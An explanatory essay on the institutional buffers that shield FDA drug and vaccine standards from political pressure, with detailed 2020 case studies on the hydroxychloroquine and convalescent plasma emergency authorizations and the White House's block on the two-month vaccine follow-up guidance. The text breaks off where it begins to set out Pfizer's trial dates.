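# Institutional Buffers That Protect Regulatory Standards from Political Pressure

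## How a regulator sets a standard and what protects it

Before a company may sell a new drug or vaccine, a government agency has to judge whether the product works and is safe enough to use. The agency's standard is the evidence it requires before it approves or authorizes the product. Meeting a standard takes time because investigators must enroll volunteers and wait to see who falls ill. Political leaders who face an epidemic or an election may want the product sooner and can press the agency to ask for less evidence or to judge thin evidence generously. Institutional buffers are arrangements, some based on statute and others on little more than habit, that make it harder for leaders to lower a standard or have it ignored.

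Many of the best-documented cases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs and vaccines for the American market.

### Who decides at the FDA

A company that wants approval sends its trial data to one of the FDA's review centers. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research handles most medicines, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research handles vaccines, blood products and gene therapies. The reviewers are career civil servants who are hired on merit and stay when administrations change. They include physicians, statisticians and chemists, who reanalyze the company's data and write down their conclusions. Their findings go to the center's director, who reports to the commissioner. The president appoints the commissioner with the Senate's consent and may dismiss them. The commissioner answers to the secretary of health and human services, also a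 presidential appointee, who answers to the president.

The White House can influence an agency's rules through regulatory review, which lets presidential staff examine them before publication. Every president since Richard Nixon has used some form of it, as Whelan notes in *Executive Capture of Agency Decisionmaking* (2022). In autumn 2020 the White House held up FDA guidance that asked vaccine makers for a median of two months' follow-up, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel then under Democratic control.

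By law, nearly all the authority belongs to the top officials. The drug approval law says "the Secretary" approves or refuses a drug. The secretary delegates that power to the commissioner, who delegates it to the centers. Convention, more than law, has kept politicians out of decisions on individual products. Scott Gottlieb, who was commissioner from 2017 to 2019 and now sits on Pfizer's board, described this convention in *Making the FDA Great Again* in June 2026. Under it, the commissioner sets broad rules at the president's direction, and the centers apply them to particular products. Gottlieb argues that this benefits political leaders because reforms meet less resistance from Congress, the courts and industry when respected career experts carry them out.

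The convention has weakened. Janet Woodcock headed the drug center for more than 13 years, but five people held the post in 2025 alone, according to BioWorld's *Høeg appointment as acting CDER director tied to vaccine strategy?* The fifth, Tracy Beth Høeg, had joined the agency that March as special assistant to the commissioner, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA names Tracy Beth Høeg, fresh from vaccine safety probe*. She replaced Richard Pazdur, a longtime FDA cancer official who retired within weeks of taking the job. In February 2026 Pazdur and Woodcock told a meeting that a guardrail between politics and the staff appeared to be gone, according to The Cancer Letter's *At Friends meeting, Pazdur, Woodcock lament FDA's failure*. The commissioner's office has also changed hands. Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and late that year the administration named a second acting commissioner,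 a role that does not require the Senate's consent. The appointee, Sara Brenner, had been senior counselor to the health secretary, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*.

### The two legal tests

For an ordinary approval, the U.S. Code requires the secretary to refuse a drug that lacks "substantial evidence" that it has the effect its maker claims. Congress defined the term as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. One such trial can be enough if the secretary finds that other evidence confirms it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, controls are needed because patients may improve on their own or because they expect to, and the people assessing them may be biased.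 A comparison group lets reviewers separate those influences from the drug's effect. The FDA licenses vaccines under a different statute, the Public Health Service Act, but looks for the same kind of evidence.

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is permission to use an unapproved product, or an approved one for a new purpose, during a declared emergency. Congress created this route in 2004, with biological and chemical attacks in mind, and later extended its reach. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the secretary may authorize a product on these conditions:

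- the agent behind the emergency can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- no adequate, approved and available alternative exists;
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- on the totality of the scientific evidence, it is "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective".

Data from controlled trials count toward the last of these only "if available".

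Suppose that forty hospital patients take a drug, with no comparison group, and most of them recover. Under the approval law the secretary has to refuse the drug, because nobody can tell whether the patients would have recovered anyway. Under the emergency law one official could find it reasonable to believe that the drug may work, another could decline to authorize it, and both would be acting lawfully. Political pressure works where the law leaves officials this choice. If a leader wants a license on such evidence, subordinates can answer that the law forbids it, but a leader who wants an emergency use authorization is asking them to use discretion that they already have.

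Other parts of the emergency law also offer little protection from political pressure. The secretary must consult three officials where feasible (the assistant secretary for preparedness and the directors of the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention), but the president appoints all three. The criteria do not call for an advisory committee. Congress also committed emergency use authorization decisions to "agency discretion", which ordinarily keeps judges from second-guessing them. The ordinary approval law lets only the applicant appeal to a federal court, and only when the FDA refuses or withdraws approval, so the appeal does not protect against an FDA that is too lax.

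The pandemic showed how broadly the emergency test can be applied. Between February 4, 2020 and March 8, 2021, the FDA issued more than 400 COVID-19 authorizations for products from ventilators to vaccines, based on different kinds of evidence. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021), who counted the authorizations, call the statutory threshold low and flexible.

The same discretion also lets the FDA demand far more than the statutory minimum, since the secretary "may" authorize a product but never has to. Because the agency sets this stricter emergency standard itself, political leaders can try to undo it without going to Congress. But the law requires the secretary to promptly publish each authorization and explain the reasons for it.

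### Five buffers

People who want to protect a standard can refuse to approve a product, delay the decision, expose the interference, or make the consequences worse for whoever is interfering. The five arrangements usually credited with protecting standards differ in which of these actions they allow.

| Buffer | What it is | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | Outside experts who review evidence for the agency and advise it, usually in public | Exposing a gap between evidence and decision; delay, if the agency waits for the meeting |
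| Career authority | The customary power of career staff to review products and decide on them | Refusal; delay; a written record of dissent |
| Published criteria and data | Requirements and trial results that anyone can read before the decision | Exposing a departure from the rules; raising its cost |
| Company pledge | A manufacturer's public promise not to apply before it has certain evidence | Refusal, by withholding the application |
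| Press | Reporting on the decision, often from leaks | Exposure; raising the cost |

Advisory committees have the most law behind them. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 after complaints that such committees duplicated one another, escaped control and met behind closed doors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010). The act requires formal reporting and oversight and, with exceptions, meetings open to the public. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view, and the text reproduced in GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013) calls for provisions to stop the appointing authority from inappropriately influencing the advice. For committees that the executive branch sets up itself, both requirements apply only "to the extent they are applicable", and Congress never defined that extent, as the National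 Academies point out. Judges have also disagreed over whether courts can enforce balance. The Ninth Circuit held in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade* (2008) that they could not for trade committees, while an opinion in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* treated balance as a measurable limit on officials.

Openness is the more dependable protection. For a March 2026 meeting of its vaccine committee, the FDA planned to post the background papers two business days ahead, stream the meeting live and give the public an hour to speak, according to FDA's *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee March 12, 2026 Meeting Announcement* (2026). The committee's recommendations are not binding, though the FDA says it generally follows them. A commissioner can still reject them, but the public will have had access to the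 same data.

Career staff, unlike outside advisers, can withhold a signature, but they are also subordinates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, interviewed employees and ran a confidential hotline for its report *Scientific Integrity* (2022). Staff at the FDA, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health described incidents that they saw as political interference but had not reported. Some feared retaliation, some did not know how to report the incidents, and some assumed that their leaders already knew. The agencies in the review identified no formal internal allegations of political interference from 2010 through 2021. A lack of formal complaints is therefore poor evidence that nobody interfered.

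The FDA adopted a definition of political interference and a reporting procedure in December 2023. In May 2025, a presidential order revoked Biden-era scientific integrity policies, told agencies to restore those in force on January 19, 2021, and called for new ones under a "senior appointee" in each agency, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. A political appointee would therefore administer the rules on political interference. Staff numbers also matter. Gottlieb reports that about half of the roughly 100 clinical reviewers in the FDA's cancer center have left since January 2025.

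Written criteria give staff something to cite when they resist a demand. One of eleven experts GAO convened for *CARES Act* (2023) said that integrity policies "can fortify decision makers and give them something to point to". The CDC's weekly scientific bulletin had no such written protection. By long but unwritten custom, the CDC showed outsiders only the titles of forthcoming articles. The agency dropped the custom in May 2020, citing the government-wide pandemic response, and for the rest of the year a political appointee outside the CDC asked for changes to articles before publication. The experts also said that openness can slow a decision and make officials less willing to voice an unpopular opinion. GAO did not test whether any of the safeguards they proposed works.

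The emergency law supports a company's pledge because it gives the secretary no power to make anyone carry out an activity that an emergency use authorization (EUA) permits. The government can authorize a vaccine but cannot use that law to force its maker to ship it. The pledge is effective only where the company controls the product and the data. In March 2020, for example, a federal research office itself requested the authorization for an old malaria drug.

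Reporters have no formal power over a decision and depend on someone inside to talk. They help by exposing what Whelan calls covert interference, such as private meetings and implicit threats. Overt acts like executive orders are already visible and open to challenge. Once a newspaper describes a private demand, the official who made it has to defend it.

### Pressure and legitimate control

Leaders can press an agency to lower the standard itself, so that every applicant needs less evidence, or they can press officials to change how they judge a product against the existing standard. A change to the standard usually leaves a document, but a lenient judgment may leave no record except a meeting in someone's calendar. BioCentury's *Continuing signs of political involvement at FDA* (2026) used such calendars to show that political appointees had met Republican lawmakers and companies that wanted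 regulatory decisions reversed or softened. Pressure can also delay decisions. According to CBS News, in April 2025 Brenner, then a senior FDA official, told vaccine staff to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA approved it the following month with restrictions that it had not previously imposed.

Gottlieb thinks elected officials should influence policy questions about how flexible the standard should be for a new technology and how much uncertainty society will accept for faster access. He would have the centers decide, without political influence, whether a given product meets the standard. The distinction is useful, but it is less clear when only one product is waiting for approval, because loosening the general rule then in effect approves that product.

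Presidents and legislators also have the right to supervise the agency. Fernandez Lynch, Lurie and Cohen (2024), in *Checks and Balances on FDA's Authority*, answered the charge that the FDA is unaccountable by pointing to the legal, legislative and executive checks on it. Whelan accepts that a president may influence agencies, and may do so more in an emergency, but she objects to interference in scientific findings, above all when it is covert or when officials present a policy choice as a scientific one. She calls the result "internal agency capture". Supporters of the unitary executive theory, who hold that the president may direct the whole executive branch, reject the idea that a president can capture an agency he already has the right to control.

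GAO's working definition of interference is influence that seeks to undermine an agency's impartiality, nonpartisanship or professional judgment. Its experts thought it proper for an appointee to ask an agency to speed up a project, but improper to distort the science behind a decision. Outsiders can find it hard to tell proper influence from interference. A White House call asking when a vaccine will be ready may be ordinary supervision, or the official who takes it may hear it as a threat. Pressure from members of Congress can be just as hard to classify. The FDA cleared the Menaflex knee implant although its own scientific reviewers had concluded that the device was not safe. The agency's 2009 review, which Whelan cites, criticized its failure to respond properly to outside pressure. Others reported that some of that pressure came from New Jersey congressmen.

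### Four questions for every case

Judging whether a buffer protected a standard requires knowing whether there was political pressure, whether the standard held, whether the buffer caused it to hold, and what else could explain the outcome. A story about a brave official or a leaked memo tends to combine these questions, but answering one does not settle the next.

Documents and sworn accounts are the best evidence of pressure, though their meaning can still be disputed. GAO gave its experts six alleged episodes of interference from the pandemic, all of which had drawn concern from both parties, but did not ask them to decide whether interference had occurred.

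Observers can judge whether a standard held by comparing the evidence the agency required before the pressure began with the evidence it had when it decided. The decision alone does not show this, because an agency may approve under pressure when the data meet the requirement, or refuse because officials want to avoid blame.

A buffer can be credited with protecting a standard only if someone who could lower the standard tried to and stopped, and there is some evidence of why. Accounts of such cases usually come from participants, who have reasons to remember their own part as decisive.

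Other explanations for why a standard held are often mundane. The trial may have finished before the pressure mattered, or a company may have held back for fear of lawsuits. When a standard gives way, the cause may not be political. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) recounts how FDA reviewers found no satisfactory data to support effectiveness claims across all ages for Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy whose main trial had missed its goals. A more senior official approved it anyway, and observers cite the decision as a sign of industry influence. An official may also read the evidence differently. *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* (Craven, 2026) reports on a scoping paper in which Robin Forrest of the London School of Economics found such influences on drug approvals hard to measure empirically.

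The surviving record is also skewed, because most known cases of political pressure came to light through a leak, a resignation or a congressional inquiry. It contains little evidence of officials who gave in quietly, or of politicians who held back because they expected the press to report their interference.

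## Two COVID-19 treatments authorized under pressure in 2020

In 2020 President Trump publicly pushed for two COVID-19 treatments, and the FDA issued an emergency use authorization for each before any randomized trial had shown that it worked. The first was hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug also prescribed for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The second was convalescent plasma, the antibody-carrying liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. The FDA later revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization and refused to restore it, so its two decisions on that drug can be compared.

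Most of the private correspondence comes from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, whose Democratic majority published its findings in August 2022. The majority had a political interest in the conclusion, and its language is often accusatory. But much of its evidence comes from emails and text messages that officials wrote at the time, and from an interview with Stephen Hahn, whom Trump had chosen as FDA commissioner.

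### The March authorization of hydroxychloroquine

On March 19, with Hahn beside him, Trump told reporters that hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer". Two days later he promoted a French study of 36 patients and called for the drug to "be put in use IMMEDIATELY". The researchers had reported that virus levels fell further over six days in patients who took the drug than in those who did not. They had not assigned patients to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and a patient with less virus has not necessarily recovered.

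The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department's office for emergency drugs and vaccines, requested authorization on March 28 and received it the same day. In its letter, the FDA (2020) acknowledged that other countries were recommending the drug on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data", meaning laboratory experiments and reports on small groups of patients. The agency also had a brief report on 100 patients in China that did not describe its comparison group. It reasoned that in other viral illnesses, a fall in virus levels had been a sign of benefit to patients. BuzzFeed News later sued for the FDA's internal review. According to BioCentury's *Documents show minimal data supported FDA's authorization of malaria drugs for COVID-19* (2020), the reviewers emphasized the need for controlled trials but did not explain how the agency had reached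 its conclusion about the potential benefits.

The FDA limited the authorization to hospital patients weighing at least 50 kilograms who could not join a clinical trial, and to drugs from the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency reserve. The Congressional Research Service (2020) pointed out that doctors could already prescribe approved versions off-label, meaning for a use the FDA has not approved. The authorization mainly released donated supplies, including a version of the closely related drug chloroquine that the FDA had not approved for any purpose.

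BARDA's director, Rick Bright, had formally requested the authorization, but he soon said that he had opposed wide use of the drug. On May 5 he filed a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower cases. He alleged that the administration had wanted to "flood" New York and New Jersey with the drug, according to the Associated Press' *Trump official ignored warning on drug, virus, says whistleblower* (2020). According to Courthouse News' summary of the complaint, four days after the "game changer" remark, the health department's general counsel told BARDA to set up a program for much broader access, in which patients would have entered their symptoms into an app instead of seeing a doctor.

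According to Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Said To Have Guided Hydroxychloroquine EUA In 'Brokered Compromise'*, Bright's complaint credited Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug center, with steering officials toward the authorization as a compromise that limited use. The complaint said Hahn favored sending the drug to pharmacies across the country. If Bright is right, a senior career official accepted weak evidence to keep the stockpile's pills inside hospitals, not simply because she gave in to pressure.

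The rest of the complaint concerns Bright's removal. Jordan (2020), writing as a senior House Republican, noted that Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary for preparedness, reassigned Bright to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on April 20. Bright said that he had given a reporter emails about the push for the drug, and that department leaders removed him within days of the article because they suspected he was the source. The full text, in The Internet Patrol's *Addendum to the Complaint of Prohibited Personnel Practice and Other Prohibited Activity*, also describes quarrels with Kadlec going back to about 2018, mostly over contracts for companies with political connections. Those quarrels could support Bright's claim that the department was open to influence, but they also gave Kadlec other reasons to want him gone. Department leaders criticized Bright's performance, and he called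 the criticism a smear.

Trump publicly promoted the drug, but the House report documents no White House order to the FDA to issue the March authorization. In April, Senator Patty Murray wrote, in a letter on Senate HELP Committee letterhead, that she was concerned about reports that Trump had pressured FDA officials to act. When the FDA announced the revocation, it maintained that it had relied on the science and data available in March. Officials could have been under pressure and still relied on that evidence, since the standard for emergency authorization was loose enough to let them say yes if they wanted to. They had no large trial to cite in resisting the president, and they had a week between his tweet and the decision.

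### What had changed by June

The FDA (2020) revoked the authorization on June 15, again on the day that BARDA asked, and published a memo explaining why. One reason was the dose. Supporters of the drug had argued that it accumulates in the lungs at levels higher than those that stopped the virus in laboratory cells. FDA pharmacologists objected that the laboratory figures measured drug in the fluid around the cells, so they should be compared with the concentration of free drug in a patient's blood plasma, which is about the same as in the fluid around lung cells. By that measure, the authorized doses were far too low, and doses large enough to work would have been too toxic.

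The French result had not held up consistently either. In a trial that randomly assigned 150 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine or ordinary care, about the same share of each group cleared the virus.

The strongest evidence came from RECOVERY, a British trial run from Oxford. Of 1,542 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 patients on usual care. Chance could explain the difference, since the ratio of death rates was 1.11 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.26. But even the most favorable end of that interval would mean only about 2% fewer deaths, or roughly one death avoided for every 200 patients. These were early results, with follow-up complete for just over 80% of patients.

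The memo also shows that the authorization had produced little useful evidence about the treatment. The stockpile had distributed about 2.4 million courses to state and local authorities by late May, but BARDA had received outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Nearly a third of them had died, but without a comparison group it was hard to tell whether the treatment had helped or harmed them.

### The Henry Ford request

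Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, did not accept the revocation. At his direction, Steven Hatfill, a physician and adjunct professor who had become a full-time White House volunteer, drafted a new request to the FDA in late June. Hatfill sent Navarro a signed draft, saying he had removed words like "idiot". He then passed the text to William O'Neill, a cardiologist at the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit, so that the request would come from a hospital group.

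Hatfill had told O'Neill never to mention the White House together with his name. On July 1, Henry Ford published a study that reported a benefit from hydroxychloroquine. Other scientists quickly criticized the study for errors and bias. Henry Ford filed the request on July 6, and Trump praised the study on Twitter the next day. The request covered prevention and the treatment of early infections, which went well beyond the March authorization. The FDA refused it around August 10.

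The campaign continued after the refusal. Three Republican senators wrote to Hahn demanding his evidence, and Hatfill reviewed a draft of their letter. In late August one of the three, Ron Johnson, met the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows. Johnson reported that Meadows would ask Alex Azar, the health secretary, to issue whatever approval the department could. He added that nobody in the administration except Trump, Meadows and Navarro wanted to touch the drug "with a 100' pole". In September Hatfill urged Meadows to dismiss Hahn and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, but both kept their posts.

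Hahn told the subcommittee that Navarro's pressure on him had been inappropriate. Hatfill denied wrongdoing and told the Associated Press that he and Navarro had "simply followed the science", while Navarro objected to the claim that the drug was dangerous (Perrone and Freking, 2022, *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment*). According to Axios' *House COVID panel documents Trump pressure campaign on FDA*, Johnson's spokesperson called the findings a smear against good-faith efforts to promote early treatment, and Henry Ford promised an investigation and said that it had studied the drug when no treatments were known.

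The legal test was the same in August as in March and the documented pressure was heavier, but the evidence was very different. In March, officials would have had to base a refusal on the lack of good data, and supporters could have answered that patients were dying and the drug was familiar. By August, Hahn could point to a large randomized trial, and NIH guidelines advised against the drug outside clinical trials. FDA staff had also filed separate reviews of the dose, the side effects and the published studies in May, and the June memo made their conclusions public. An official who wanted to reverse the decision would have had to explain what was wrong with those conclusions.

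Career review and published reasons therefore deserve some of the credit, though the data were unusually clear. The campaign's weakness inside the government also helped. The office that had requested the first authorization had asked the FDA to end it, and Kadlec, Bright's former superior, told the subcommittee that the drug was "a dead issue to me" after the revocation. By law, Azar could have issued an authorization himself but did not. The record does not show whether he agreed with the scientists, feared the publicity or was never seriously asked.

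Some officials tried to encourage use of the drug without changing the FDA's decision. In late July, with the Henry Ford request still pending, the health department's general counsel circulated a document stressing that doctors could still prescribe the drug off-label. A political adviser, Paul Alexander, wanted to delete the word "serious" from the document's warning about adverse events.

### Convalescent plasma and the Republican convention

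Doctors had used convalescent plasma against other infections and generally considered it safe. Hahn said the FDA had struggled to persuade academic hospitals to run randomized trials of it for COVID-19. In early April the agency instead began an expanded access program with the Mayo Clinic, which let patients receive plasma outside a trial while doctors recorded their outcomes. Such a program can supply plasma quickly but has no comparison group.

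By the end of July the FDA was preparing to authorize plasma around the second week of August. Francis Collins, the NIH director, and other health officials objected that there was not enough data on whether it worked, and the FDA postponed its decision while it gathered more. Collins later told a White House meeting that Trump had expressed "dismay" at possible NIH roadblocks. According to press reports that the subcommittee cites, Trump complained to Collins that doctors were hurting his poll numbers and demanded the authorization by Friday, August 21, three days before the Republican National Convention was to open.

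Aides followed the timing closely. Alexander sent Hahn a table of plasma studies "to help give us cover in our decisions". On Friday, August 21, Hahn's chief of staff wrote that she would like to tell Meadows the authorization was done. On Saturday, Trump accused the FDA on Twitter of deliberately delaying treatments and vaccines until after the election. Hahn called him that afternoon and said the agency was close to a decision or had made one. The FDA issued the authorization on Sunday, August 23.

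The pressure on Hahn is well documented, but its effect on the decision is harder to establish. Some FDA officials had favored an authorization before Trump complained, and the agency's original target date was earlier than the one he demanded. Peter Marks, the career scientist who headed the FDA's biologics center, had told Hahn on Friday that he expected the results of a new analysis by Sunday, which may partly explain the timing. Perrone and Freking found no evidence that White House efforts had changed FDA decisions on any therapy. However, the agency had held off because senior scientists thought the evidence was too weak, and it then granted the authorization after a further analysis of plasma samples, without a randomized trial showing a benefit.

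An advisory committee could have made that disagreement public before the decision. Neither the FDA's letters and memo on hydroxychloroquine nor the House account of the plasma decision mentions a committee meeting, and the emergency law did not require one. Collins's objection therefore stayed among officials, and the president could intervene in private.

### The 35 percent error

At a White House press conference that Sunday, Hahn said that if the data held up, 35 of every 100 people sick with COVID-19 "would have been saved" by plasma. The number came from an email the night before in which Marks reported "a 35% improvement in survival" after seven days. That improvement was among patients under 80 who were not on a ventilator and received plasma within three days of diagnosis. Both groups in the comparison received plasma, one with high levels of antibodies and the other with lower levels.

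The most widely quoted figures from the Mayo program as a whole show what went wrong.

| Within seven days | Plasma low in antibodies | Plasma high in antibodies | Absolute difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 patients | 13.7 | 8.9 | 4.8 fewer | 35% fewer |
| Survivors per 100 patients | 86.3 | 91.1 | 4.8 more | 5.6% more |

The 35% is a relative fall in deaths (4.8 divided by 13.7), or about five lives per 100 patients. Hahn's version was impossible on these figures, because fewer than 14 of every 100 patients on the weaker plasma died in the first week, so no treatment could have saved 35 of them in that time. The phrase in Marks's email made this mistake easy to make because it applied the 35% to survival. If 86 of 100 patients already survive, a 35% improvement would mean about 117 survivors.

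Even the figure of five lives came from comparing two kinds of plasma. Without an untreated group, the data could not show whether either kind was better than ordinary care. RECOVERY also randomly assigned some patients to receive plasma, and its investigators reported in 2021 that 24% of hospital patients died within 28 days whether they received it or not. Some trials that gave antibody-rich plasma early, to people outside hospital, had better results.

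At the press conference, Azar said that plasma reduced mortality by 35%, and Trump said it was "proven" to do so. Neither mentioned that the comparison was with weaker plasma. An FDA Twitter account then made a different claim, that plasma had benefited 35% of patients. Emily Miller, a political appointee, controlled the account. The White House had recently insisted on putting her in charge of the agency's media office, a job that career officials usually hold. Before the press conference, she had advised Hahn to "message positive always".

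Scientists objected publicly at once. One of the Mayo researchers told reporters that he had no idea where Hahn's figure came from. On August 24 Hahn apologized in tweets that he said he had not cleared through the administration's usual channels, and he later described the survival benefit as "small". He also reassigned Miller. Alexander insisted that Hahn had nothing to correct, because the 35% was accurate as a relative reduction in risk. The health department then directed the FDA to cancel its contract with Wayne Pines, the consultant who had advised Hahn to apologize. The subcommittee described this as possible retaliation. Trump and Azar never corrected their own statements.

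## The vaccine guidance the White House blocked in autumn 2020

Hahn's mistake about plasma changed how he dealt with the White House. Within days he told senior FDA scientists that he would take White House calls himself, to build what he called a "cocoon" around the agency, according to an inside account carried by Deccan Herald. The next dispute was over vaccines, which Trump kept suggesting could be ready before the election on November 3. The FDA wanted manufacturers to follow trial participants for a median of two months after their last dose before asking for an emergency use authorization. The White House held up the guidance containing this requirement, but FDA officials published the requirement in an appendix to a different document.

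### Why the FDA asked for two months

A median follow-up of two months means that at least half of a trial's participants received their last dose at least two months ago. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the FDA chose the two-month median in the summer of 2020, after reviewing published studies and its own experience of when harmful reactions appear. The agency informally told manufacturers about it while they were designing their phase 3 trials, the large final trials that test whether a vaccine works.

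That October, two officials in the agency's vaccine office set out the medical reasons for two months of follow-up in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (Krause and Gruber, 2020). Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks of the injection, so two months leaves time to notice and investigate a reaction that begins near the end of those six weeks. The officials also wanted some sign of whether protection would last. The body's first antibodies peak within two to four weeks of vaccination, so a vaccine could do well in an early count of cases and then fade. Natural immunity to coronaviruses is fairly short-lived, and a substantial decline might begin to show in the second month.

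Another worry was that a vaccine might make a later infection worse. Researchers had seen this in animals given experimental vaccines against SARS and MERS, diseases caused by related viruses. The FDA therefore wanted to see about five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group. If the vaccinated group had far fewer by then, the vaccine was probably not making the disease worse.

The two-month follow-up period was a compromise. The FDA generally requires at least six months of safety follow-up for a full license, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing. Krause and Gruber acknowledged a case for waiting longer, since some of the vaccines used technology that no licensed vaccine had used before. Marks, the biologics center's director, said in an interview that a median of seven weeks would not be a problem, because more safety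 data would come in during the agency's review (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*).

Even a longer wait would not have revealed very rare side effects. The FDA expected at least a month of follow-up on well over 3,000 vaccinated people. If none of 3,000 people has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, according to a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of people).

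The requirement was part of a much stricter emergency standard than the one the FDA had applied to hydroxychloroquine in March. The statute was the same, but a vaccine would go to millions of healthy people. In its formal guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), the FDA asked for at least one well-designed phase 3 trial showing an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. But the FDA labeled the guidance nonbinding, so the agency or the health secretary could still lawfully authorize a vaccine on less evidence.

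### The White House objections

A small team in the vaccine office drafted the guidance in early September. Manufacturers had been asking privately what they would need to get an authorization, and some FDA regulators feared that a company would rush to apply with early results. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, had repeatedly said that his company might have a result by late October. In September, nine manufacturers pledged not to apply before a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

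The FDA sent the draft to the health department and the White House for clearance. From about mid-September, it discussed the timeline and scientific rationale in several meetings and calls with Azar and two of his aides, Brian Harrison and Paul Mango. None of the three was a doctor or a vaccine specialist. FDA leaders still expected approval. On September 18, Hahn's chief of staff, Keagan Lenihan, texted a suggestion to release the guidance the following Wednesday, when Hahn was due to testify in the Senate. On September 21, she expected Mango to "take a quick look and clear".

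Hahn testified that Wednesday, September 23, without mentioning the two months. The same day he left a virtual meeting of the White House coronavirus task force to take a call from Meadows. Two officials told reporters that Meadows called the guidance unnecessary, warned that it would delay a vaccine and wanted Hahn to drop it. That evening Trump said at a press conference that the guidance looked like "a political move" and that the White House "may or may not approve it".

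Meadows directed Hahn to discuss the text with a group of White House and health department officials, who asked him to consider changes. Hahn told the subcommittee that he objected because the contents should remain a scientific and clinical matter, and because reporters would obviously find out about any change, which would further reduce confidence in vaccines. The prospect of press coverage gave him a reason to refuse that did not depend on the merits of the two-month requirement.

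Administration officials gave conflicting accounts of the delay. One confirmed to the Associated Press that the White House had blocked the guidance because it saw "no clinical or medical reason" for the two-month requirement, according to WHYY's *FDA discloses vaccine guidelines blocked by White House*. Another denied a serious rift and said Meadows only worried that new rules mid-trial would confuse manufacturers, according to the Deccan Herald. Two more insisted the guidance had gone through review and was never blocked, according to KUNC (2020).

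The evidence fits the first explanation best. Marks had said publicly that the companies already knew what the FDA expected. Executives at Johnson & Johnson and Merck wanted the guidance released, and the industry's trade association wrote to the administration asking for it, partly to strengthen public confidence. Lenihan also called the document "the guidance we couldn't get out" in an October 6 text to Mango, which is hard to reconcile with the account of an ordinary review.

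### How the appendix came about

Marks, who had said in August that he would resign if the government pushed through an unproven vaccine, kept pressing for a decision. On the weekend after Trump's remarks, he sent Hahn the World Health Organization's proposed criteria and pointed out that the FDA could fairly claim to be less stringent than the WHO. On Tuesday, September 29, he wrote that the ambiguity was creating "more problems than a decision one way or the other". Lenihan replied that Hahn was still calling colleagues at the White House and the health department. Marks proposed that they decide by the end of the day whether the guidance was dead.

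Later that day he sent Amy Abernethy, Hahn's deputy, an early draft of the briefing papers the FDA was preparing for an October 22 meeting of its vaccine advisory committee, the outside experts known as VRBPAC. The papers became the way around the White House's block, because an appendix summarized the agency's advice to manufacturers, including the two months.

Within days of sending the guidance to the White House, FDA scientists began looking for another way to publish it, according to Deccan Herald. They chose the committee papers because these were likely to attract less attention. They condensed the guidance, reordered its paragraphs and gave it a new title. The emails show that Marks circulated the draft, but not who first had the idea. He had also called the recommendations "aspirational", which some people took as an attempt to make them look less important to officials who might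 obstruct them.

The FDA posted the papers on the morning of October 6, more than two weeks before the meeting, although it usually posts such papers only a few days ahead. Newspapers had reported the evening before that the White House was blocking the guidance. Hahn gave the White House notice that the papers were coming, about an hour ahead according to one official, but did not ask for approval. The second appendix to the FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020) advised that phase 3 data should cover a median of at least two months after the last dose, in almost the same words as the blocked guidance.

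Hours later, Meadows told Hahn by phone that the White House had approved the formal guidance, and the FDA published it that day. Trump complained on Twitter that the new rules would make it harder to approve vaccines before Election Day and called them "another political hit job", according to Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance*.

Nobody has documented why Meadows gave way. The timing suggests that publication was the main reason, since he had refused for about two weeks and relented within hours of it. Once the requirement was public, withholding the formal version would have achieved little and drawn more press coverage. Some White House officials had argued in private that the industry opposed the guidance, so the manufacturers' support for it also weakened the White House's position. When Politico reported that drug companies were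 working with the White House against the stricter rules, Bourla denied that Pfizer had ever discussed the rules with the White House.

Publishing the advice made little practical difference to the companies, which already had it. It mattered more to outsiders, who could now compare any later decision with a written standard. The FDA also said in the briefing papers that it expected to hold an open committee meeting before authorizing any COVID-19 vaccine, although the emergency law does not require one. If officials had later accepted less evidence, they would probably have had to defend that decision at a public meeting.

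### The dates for Pfizer

Trump and Meadows believed that two months of follow-up would push a vaccine past the election. Pfizer's trial was the furthest ahead, so its dates show whether they were right. According to Pfizer (2020), the trial opened on July 27, and participants were to receive two doses 21 days apart.

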